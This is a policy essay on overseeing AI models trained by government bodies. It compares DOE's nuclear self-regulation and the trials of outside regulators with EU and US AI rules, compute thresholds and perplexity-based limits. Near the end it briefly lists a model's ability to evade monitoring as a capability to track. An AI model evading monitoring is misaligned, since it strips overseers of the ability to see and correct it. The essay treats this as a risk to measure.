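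DOE can also fine its contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules, but in the 1990s this worked poorly for some nonprofit contractors, the organisations most like those that might train AI models. The law exempted them, so DOE waived about $600,000 of $1.8 million in penalties, according to GAO's *Department of Energy Should Strengthen Its Enforcement Program*. DOE wanted to keep and even expand the exemption, but Congress replaced it in 2005 with a cap linked to the contractor's fee. Fines on contractors still do little when DOE itself makes the unsafe decision.

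### The 1990s trial of outside regulation

In 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced that DOE would seek outside regulation of worker safety. In December 1995 a committee she had set up recommended that the NRC or a restructured DNFSB regulate nuclear safety at all DOE sites, and that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, protect most of the workers. The committee argued that widespread contamination and the huge cost of cleanup were "clear evidence" that self-regulation had failed.

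DOE accepted the idea in 1996 and planned to give up self-regulation over ten years. But the next Secretary, Federico Peña, decided to test it first by having NRC and OSHA staff inspect selected sites as if they were already the regulators. DOE had planned to include 6 to 10 sites but completed only three NRC trials, none at a defence facility: at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, at a radiochemistry centre in Oak Ridge, and at a storage pool for used reactor fuel at Savannah River in South Carolina.

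The NRC concluded that it could license the Berkeley and Oak Ridge sites immediately. Savannah River would need some changes first, but the inspectors found nothing there that required prompt correction. In *External Regulation of DOE Facilities* (Dicus, 1999), the NRC's chairman told Congress that DOE's requirements, "when adhered to", generally produced a level of safety similar to that of the NRC's.

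OSHA found more problems, including 75 violations at Oak Ridge, 54 of which it classed as serious. Its simulated fines were $75,000 at Oak Ridge and $58,000 at Berkeley. The trial showed that outsiders could find hazards at a laboratory that DOE already supervised. It did not show that DOE was unusually careless, because OSHA officials told GAO that they would expect similar results at private sites of the same size.

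The agencies disagreed most about cost. DOE estimated that the move to NRC regulation would cost $7–23 million for the three sites, plus $2–4 million a year for inspections. It warned that the cost could be much higher if the NRC applied its rules inflexibly. The NRC thought these estimates were considerably too high.

Jones found that DOE's largest risk figure, $75 million for dismantling two disused particle accelerators at Berkeley, had little to do with regulation, because the laboratory had always planned to dismantle them. The figure was over 400 times DOE's basic estimate of $170,000 for the site. It came from a 1992 report, although the laboratory had given DOE newer data showing about half that cost. The NRC had also said it would probably grant a waiver to give the laboratory more time. DOE also counted $4 million for radiation alarms at Oak Ridge that the NRC would probably not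 have required.

Energy Secretary Bill Richardson abandoned the plan in February 1999. He wrote that the trials had not shown many of the expected benefits, and that the costs and difficulties appeared to outweigh the benefits. GAO disagreed, concluding that outside regulation improved safety and accountability and was unlikely to be prohibitively expensive.

Congress tried again in 2001. A conference report, which explains what legislators expect from a spending law, directed DOE to plan the transfer of its ten science laboratories to the NRC and OSHA. DOE responded in July 2002 with a proposal for more studies. *Observations on Externally Regulating Nuclear and Worker Safety in DOE's Science Laboratories* (Jones, 2002) said the remaining question was how DOE should make the change, not whether it should, but the transfer never happened.

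Recent policy has moved in the opposite direction. Executive Order 14301, quoted in a DOE (2025) reactor safety standard, directed DOE to greatly speed up its own approval of advanced reactors so that qualified test reactors could be running within two years of a complete application. DOE therefore both promotes and approves the same reactors, much as the AEC once did.

### The arguments on each side

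The best argument for self-regulation is national security. In its 1998 report, the DNFSB warned that licensing and lawsuits could delay weapons work for so long that other countries might doubt the US nuclear deterrent. It also expected outside regulation to cost more and to add little to public trust, which in its view depended on how well DOE did its job. DOE and its contractors also know their unusual facilities better than an outside regulator would at first.

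The DNFSB had an interest in the outcome because a regulator might have replaced it. Its argument also relied on the success of an advisory system that the DNFSB itself says DOE is now obstructing. The NRC stood to gain a larger role, although its chairman said it was not seeking the work. She insisted on extra money and staff because the NRC's staffing was at its lowest level in 20 years.

The main argument for an outside regulator is that DOE has a conflict of interest, since the managers responsible for production targets also decide how much safety is enough. The contamination at the weapons sites suggests that this conflict matters in practice, and the 1995 committee concluded that DOE had used secrecy to avoid public scrutiny. An outside regulator's rules could also be more stable, because a new Secretary could not rewrite them as easily.

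The laboratory contractors that GAO interviewed, who did most of DOE's science work, all supported external regulation as long as DOE reduced its own safety oversight. They thought they could cut their environment, safety and health staff by up to 30%. Battelle, which helped run several DOE laboratories, reported that its own externally regulated laboratories spent a third to a half less on this work as a share of costs.

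Other countries' experience weakens the secrecy argument. In 2002 Belgium, France, Switzerland and the UK all used outside regulators for government-owned civilian nuclear research. France and the UK also used them for parts of their nuclear weapons research, which shows that an outside regulator can work with nuclear secrets. British officials told GAO that the move to outside regulation had improved safety and made workers freer to raise concerns, but GAO had no other evidence for this.

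The case for outside regulation was therefore strong at DOE's science laboratories but less certain at the weapons sites, because DOE had left those sites out of the trials.

### Where AI differs

Most nuclear contamination stays where inspectors can find it, and a regulator can order a clean-up, however slow and expensive, but copied model weights may be impossible to recover. An adviser that reports problems to Congress twice a year would often be too late, because an AI overseer needs to act before a release, and preferably before training, when it can still check the supercomputer's security.

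AI also has no agreed safety standard. The NRC could compare Berkeley's procedures with its existing rules, and OSHA could count violations, but frontier model developers mostly write their own limits on acceptable risk. A new AI regulator would therefore have to rely more on judgement, which would make its decisions easier to dispute. The lack of a standard also makes self-regulation worse, because an agency that badly wants to release a model could choose its standard after seeing the test results.

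The argument about delay is in one way stronger for AI than for reactors, which take years to build and run for decades. Solstice could train a 10^26 FLOP model in one to two weeks, and the model might be out of date within a year, so a six-month licence review would use up much of its useful life. However, a laboratory would need months to prepare such a run, so an overseer could review the plan and security arrangements before the machine was free.

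Cost is a weaker objection than it was for nuclear sites. An AI regulator would not require anyone to rebuild an old laboratory, and even very extensive testing needs only a few per cent of the computing time used for training. Finding staff would be harder, because the NRC had regulated civilian reactors for more than 20 years before it visited Berkeley, whereas the United States has no established AI regulator with comparable experience. DOE might also know more than anyone else about the nuclear dangers of its own models, so an outside evaluator would need DOE's specialists but would have to be independent of its managers.

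### The European Commission's double role

The AI Act gives national governments an outside supervisor, the European Commission. If a German ministry released a systemic-risk model, the Commission would enforce the rules and would normally have little reason to protect the ministry.

The Commission has a conflict of interest in overseeing the EU's own projects. It sits on EuroHPC JU's Governing Board, which selects the gigafactory consortia, and on each site's public governance body. It also chose EUROPA and wants the model to succeed. The AI Office, which would investigate Domyn if something went wrong, is part of the Commission department that handles EuroHPC policy.

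This is less serious than the AEC's conflict of interest, because the Commission does not train the models or run the machines. But the Commission has a lot of discretion over which models to classify as systemic-risk and how much to fine. Domyn could challenge an overly strict decision in court, but it would have no reason to challenge an overly lenient one, and outsiders might never see the evidence.

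The Council of the European Union's gigafactory regulation requires the hosting agreement to contain "enhanced conflict-of-interest safeguards" for any technology supplier in the consortium. The regulation's article on gigafactories has no similar safeguard for the Commission's roles as funder and enforcer.

It is unclear who would supervise an EU body that became a provider, for example by releasing a model under an EU brand. In the AI Act as adopted in 2024, Article 70 makes the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent EU authority, responsible for supervising EU institutions and bodies that the Act covers. But Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. If Article 88 prevails, the Commission would have to supervise itself or EuroHPC JU, a separate body it funds and helps to govern.

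Supervision by the data protection authority would make more sense, since the Commission is unlikely to fine itself. But the authority specializes mainly in privacy and would need outside help to evaluate a frontier model. Its power to fine is also weaker, since Article 100 limits its fines on EU bodies to €750,000 for most breaches, while the Commission can fine other providers of general-purpose models €15 million or more.

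### Would the new US bills cover DOE?

It is unclear whether any of the three main proposals in Congress for regulating frontier AI would cover a model that DOE trained. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That comparison describes duties for AI companies and does not mention federal developers.

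| Bill | Who would test models | Main rule | Effect on a national laboratory, if covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Outside scrutiny, with no fixed standard to meet |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before release | Possibly none for a model kept inside the laboratory |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the developer | Testing before internal or external deployment, against government standards | Would reach models for internal use |

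The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, was clearly written for companies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said it focused only on a "handful of companies". Its requirements varied with the developer's size, a standard that would be difficult to apply to a laboratory that sells nothing. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill.

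Whether a federal bill covers government developers will probably depend on how it defines "developer." If it applies to any "person" who trains a model, courts would presume that it leaves out federal agencies. The Supreme Court applied that presumption to the Postal Service in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019). The same wording could still cover Argonne's contractor. The contractor could claim immunity from a state law but not from a federal one, because Congress can regulate federal contractors.

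The SAFE AI Act would be the most useful of the three for overseeing a government developer. DOE might never release a model trained on classified nuclear data. A rule that applies only at release could miss such a model, but the bill's testing before internal use would cover it. The bill would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, but that might still be before a laboratory trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

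Even if Congress added DOE to one of these bills, the regulator would not be fully independent. The Secretaries of Commerce and Energy both work for the President, who could settle a dispute in DOE's favour. Hashim and colleagues suggest that the administration already controls frontier releases in a way similar to the MONITOR Act's approval system. That is a form of outside oversight when a company develops the model, but if DOE developed it, the administration would be judging its own model.

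### What kind of oversight could work?

The nuclear record offers evidence on four possible remedies.

| Remedy | Nuclear example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate regulator | The NRC at civilian plants | Can refuse permission | Slow to set up and needs many specialists |
| Inspectors inside the developer | The DNFSB's resident inspectors | See problems early | Depend on the developer for access |
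| Outside advisory board | The DNFSB | Cheap, and can work with secret material | The developer can ignore it |
| Duties written into funding law | Congress's 2001 instruction to DOE | Can cover one machine or project quickly | Weak unless the duty is binding |

A separate regulator would be the best long-term arrangement, because it could refuse permission even when a Secretary disagreed. Congress gave the NRC five commissioners with fixed terms so that it would have some independence from the President, and an AI regulator would need similar protection. It would also need enough staff to do more than read DOE's own reports. Setting one up only for government models would be wasteful, since there may be very few, so it would be better for one regulator to oversee both companies and federal developers.

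Inspectors could start sooner. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could work at Argonne as easily as at OpenAI if Congress gave them security clearances and a right to test the most capable version of each model. The White House's SI Force has already given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. But DOE has cut the DNFSB's inspectors off from meetings and records even though they have a legal right of access. For AI, denying access should have an automatic consequence, such as suspending the project's computing time until the inspectors can do their work.

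An advisory board would be the easiest remedy for DOE to accept, but also the easiest to ignore. It could still be useful for classified models, where few other outsiders would see the evidence. Congress could avoid some of the DNFSB's problems by letting members stay until their successors arrive and letting the staff publish unclassified findings without DOE's agreement.

Funding law is the most practical place to start. Congress could forbid DOE to spend money on a training run above 10^25 or 10^26 operations until an independent evaluator had approved the security plan. It could also require a second evaluation before anyone used or released the model. The condition would have to be in the law itself, because conference reports are not legally binding. In 2001 Congress put its instruction in a conference report, and DOE responded by asking for more study.

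The EU has a similar opportunity in its next long-term budget, which is supposed to pay for expanding the gigafactories. The European Parliament and the member states could make part of that money conditional on independent evaluation of any systemic-risk model that the EU selects or commissions. The AI Act already lets the Commission appoint outside experts to evaluate models on its behalf. The Commission could appoint them for EUROPA without waiting for the new budget, and promise in advance to publish their conclusions.

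## Does crossing the threshold still indicate a dangerous model?

Crossing the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP is now only weak evidence that a model is dangerous. A public model that crosses it in 2027 or 2028 will probably be one of a hundred or more that have done so, and the largest training run with a public estimate used 46 times the threshold. Staying below the threshold doesn't show that a model is safe either, because developers keep making more capable models with the same amount of compute.

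### How many models have crossed?

The most detailed public count comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, and dates from mid-2025. Epoch found 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that probably fell below that level but may have reached it. Only two had numerical estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The Opus 4 estimate is speculative, and Epoch thought the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25.

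Few developers publish their training compute, so Epoch often estimates it from a model's test scores. When Epoch tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Claude 3 Opus, which Epoch estimates at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP this way, could therefore be below the EU threshold. Eight of the 33 models have no numerical estimate.

The table adds forecasts from *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2025). Epoch's forecast covers only notable models with a new training run, so the full numbers would be higher.

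| Threshold | Date | Number of models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | Mid-2025 | 33, and possibly 22 more | Count by Epoch AI |
| 10^26 | Mid-2025 | 2 with numerical estimates | Count by Epoch AI |
| 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 (range 10–80) | Forecast by Epoch AI |
| 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103–306 | Forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
| 10^26 | 2030 | 235 (range 61–528) | Forecast by Epoch AI |

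The forecast of 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 may be too high. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes training after pre-training. Outsiders had guessed higher, and Vladimir Nesov, who replied to that post, had put the Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26. But McCandlish's statement covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest may still exceed 10^26. Its rivals' models may exceed it too, since McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than they do.

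### Dangerous compared with what?

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches or exceeds the most advanced models. This presumption was reasonable when negotiators agreed on the text in December 2023. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, the leading model at the time, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and only a handful of others were in the same range. By mid-2025 Epoch's list included Metabrain, a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, though hardly anyone would have called it one of the most advanced models.

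Under the Act, a model's legal status depends on how capable other models are, but its danger depends partly on what it can do regardless of them. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold every year, a run of 10^25 FLOP in 2028 would match a run of about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP using 2023 methods, which is more than any run with a public estimate so far. The resulting model could be more dangerous than any that existed when lawmakers chose the threshold and still be far behind the best models of 2028.

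A provider in that position would have a good chance of rebutting the presumption, but it shouldn't always succeed. If the better models run only on company servers with safeguards, publishing the weights of a weaker one could still help an attacker.

### Should the EU raise the figure or lower it?

France and Germany pushed the Commission in 2025 to raise the threshold, mainly to spare local companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising it and giving providers a way to rebut the presumption.

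Anthropic, by contrast, has proposed since June 2026 to lower the American threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25. McCandlish argued that a 10^26 threshold alone misses capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, so the proposal isn't obviously self-serving.

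Article 51 gives some support to both positions. As reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, it gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples of developments that might make it necessary to update the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a dangerous model then needs less compute, while better hardware is a reason to raise it, because large training runs become affordable for a greater number of ordinary projects.

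The Commission could make either change by delegated act, though Parliament or the Council can block the act by objecting within three months. It has not publicly committed to a change. According to LexisNexis's summary, the Commission's internal priorities for 2026 put the compute threshold ahead of the other criteria for systemic risk. If it acts at all, it is therefore more likely to change the number before it improves the test.

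On Epoch's mid-2025 list, a threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have covered roughly the top 10 to 20 models, which is the range Erben and colleagues recommended. Twelve models had estimates at or above it, and the eight without estimates could have brought the total to 20. The right threshold today is probably somewhat higher, but the disclosure about Claude is a strong argument against raising it to 10^26, because the presumption would then miss several of the models it is meant to cover.

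The Commission would still have to express the rule as a number. A developer can't tell before training whether its model will rank fifteenth or thirtieth, because its competitors keep their compute secret. Erben and colleagues suggest regular reviews, which would let the Commission aim for a rank while giving developers a fixed figure to plan with.

### Why compute has become a weaker guide

Training used to consist mostly of pre-training, so more compute usually meant a larger model, more data and better results. Erben and colleagues list several changes that have weakened this link. They add that their own advice would probably have been different a year earlier because the field moves so fast.

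Models such as OpenAI's o1 can now reason for longer when they answer, and none of that computation counts as training compute. Public supercomputers are well suited to this work. At an assumed 10% utilisation, all of JUPITER could run about 850,000 copies of a model with 28 billion active parameters, each writing 50 tokens a second. A regulator who looked only at how the model was trained would not learn about this capacity.

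Synthetic data and self-play have also made it less clear what counts as training. In self-play, a program practises against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did with chess and Go. Most of the computation goes into producing the games rather than adjusting the parameters. Language models can learn in a similar way by attempting problems and training on the successful answers.

Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and danger, because the parent model's training compute doesn't count towards the smaller model's total. A university could therefore distil a capable open-weight model and stay far below 10^25 FLOP.

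### The argument over compute thresholds

The best-known critic is Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere when she published *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number to work. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model from a research institute funded by the Abu Dhabi government. Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed it within a year. By the 6 · P · D formula, training Falcon 180B took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and training Llama 3 8B took 7.2 × 10^23, about a fifth as much.

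Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, has made the most developed defence of compute thresholds. In an earlier paper, also called *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), he and Leonie Koessler argued that compute should serve as an initial filter. Regulators would use it to identify which models to examine more closely, then use other evidence to decide what precautions each one needed. On this view, examples like Falcon do little to weaken the case for thresholds, because it is acceptable for an initial filter to flag some harmless models.

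Hooker answers that a filter still needs a good reason for being set where it is. She would keep thresholds, but recommended adjusting them to the models released each year and combining them with other measures of risk. Heim's later work for the Joint Research Centre also supports regular updates, so the two researchers disagree less than their papers' titles suggest.

The filter defence is persuasive in principle, but it doesn't quite fit the AI Act, because a provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP takes on the full systemic-risk duties, not just closer scrutiny. It keeps those duties unless the Commission accepts its arguments. A large company can easily meet unnecessary duties, but a university might have to hire a safety team for a model that needed only a week of tests. A better design would use compute to decide who must run dangerous-capability tests, and the test results to decide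 who has the heavier duties.

Compute also remains useful because the best models still seem to need a lot of it. Nesov guesses that reproducing Claude Fable 5.0 with the latest methods would take about 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. This rests on his guess about how much compute Anthropic used, so it is weak evidence. If he is right, a public project using 10^25 FLOP in 2027 would be well short of that level.

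### Public runs on both sides of the line

EUROPA shows that total training compute can be a poor measure of a model's ability. If the consortium trained a dense model with 500 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens, training would use 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold. If it built a mixture of experts that used 28 billion of those parameters for each token, training on the same data would use 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the threshold. The dense model would probably be better, but by much less than the 18-fold difference in compute.

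An inexperienced public team is more likely than a leading company to cross the threshold with a mediocre model. It may choose an old design, train on repetitive data or give the model too many parameters, and the Commission still counts the operations toward the threshold. Free computing time also gives the team less financial reason to avoid these mistakes.

It is more worrying that a dangerous model could stay below the threshold. A national laboratory could fine-tune a strong open-weight model on specialised biology or nuclear data with perhaps 10^23 FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the smallest Large Scale grant a serious training project would need, and far too little to make the laboratory a provider of a systemic-risk model under the one-third test. The model's general test scores might barely change, even if it had become much more useful to someone building a weapon. Biden's revoked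 order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but that threshold would usually not have covered a fine-tuned language model either.

### Which machines could reach a higher EU threshold?

If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, a project would normally need most of an expanded gigafactory to cross it. If the threshold were 10^27, Solstice would be the only planned public machine with a realistic chance of crossing it in 16-bit training. The table shows how much compute each machine could provide in 100 days, at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision. It assumes the gigafactories are their minimum sizes, and gives ranges for them because they could use chips from Rubins to H100s.

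| Planned machine | Whole machine for 100 days | A third of it for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Solstice, with Vera Rubin | 1.4 × 10^27 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Solstice, with Blackwell | 8.6 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| Japan's planned 27,500-chip Rubin machine | 3.8 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| Large-scale gigafactory, expanded | 1.9–3.4 × 10^26 | 0.6–1.1 × 10^26 |
| Medium-scale gigafactory, expanded | 1.4–2.6 × 10^26 | 4.7–8.5 × 10^25 |
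| Large-scale gigafactory, opening phase | 0.8–1.4 × 10^26 | 2.5–4.6 × 10^25 |
| Equinox | 8.6 × 10^25 | 2.9 × 10^25 |
| Medium-scale gigafactory, opening phase | 4.7–8.5 × 10^25 | 1.6–2.8 × 10^25 |

Every figure in the table is above the current EU threshold. If the threshold were raised to 10^26, a project with the maximum public share of a gigafactory would almost always stay below it, while a company that rented the commercial share of an expanded site could still exceed it. The increase would therefore exempt most of the EU's own projects, including EUROPA, unless the Commission designated them individually.

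Rubin chips are about 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so 8-bit training could raise the Rubin figures by up to that factor. The full gain would take Japan's machine past 10^27, but an expanded large-scale gigafactory of the minimum size would reach only about 8.4 × 10^26. A site with 200,000 H100s, the size at which EuroHPC JU stops giving bidders extra points, would need almost five months to reach 10^27 in 16-bit.

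### Other ways to pick out dangerous models

The alternatives to compute are better at some things, but most of them arrive later or suit companies better than public projects.

| Measure | When a regulator could use it | Main problem for public projects |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Says little about a particular model's abilities |
| Capability tests | During and after training | Need scarce specialists |
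| Reach | After release | Open-weight downloads are hard to trace to users |
| Developer's revenue | Before training | Free computing time doesn't show up in it |
| Perplexity | Estimated before training, measured during it | Misses later stages of training |

Capability tests come closest to measuring how dangerous a model is. But evaluators can get different results from the same model by giving it better tools or more time, and by the time a test shows that a model is dangerous, its weights already exist and need protecting. Tests therefore work best alongside compute thresholds, which a laboratory can use to decide whether to prepare its security before training.

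Besides training compute, the AI Act's criteria already include a model's reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A company with paying customers can easily count these users, but a university that posts weights on a public site might see 100,000 downloads without knowing how many came from businesses or were repeat downloads by the same user.

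Revenue is the least suitable test for public developers. California uses it to reserve the heaviest duties for large companies, but a ministry with access to a gigafactory may have no revenue. A budget test that included the market value of free computing time would be fairer. A university that used 10^25 FLOP in a training run would then count as spending about $21 million, even if it paid nothing.

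### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

The newest alternative is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) as a measure for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely next tokens. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, called the loss. Lower is better for both.

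Pachocki was thinking of voluntary limits for leading labs, not a legal threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a plan in which labs would agree not to go beyond a certain loss until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. A law could in principle use loss instead of compute. The main advantage is that loss reflects gains from better algorithms and data, which a count of operations misses. For that reason, a METR employee, speaking personally, called it "directionally much better than just compute" (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

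*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but had three objections. The first is that perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

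His second objection is that developers could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, where a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be brilliant at everything else. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pre-training would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unwanted behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

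Ivanov tested how much the first objection matters by comparing 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. This suggests that a cap on perplexity would have slowed progress by about half at most. The result might not hold for the leading closed models, especially if a cap gave their developers a reason to put all their resources into later training.

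The measure might work better for public projects than for companies. If a project publishes its base model, anyone can calculate its perplexity on the same fresh text, as Ivanov did, without having to trust the developer. The choice of text would matter, though. EUROPA is supposed to cover 24 languages, so a test in English could make it look weaker than it is, and a test in Maltese could make it look stronger than much more capable models.

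Kaplan would track three more things alongside loss: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. No compute threshold now in force includes the last two. They would be easy to add to the tests for a public model, because the evaluators would already have access to it.
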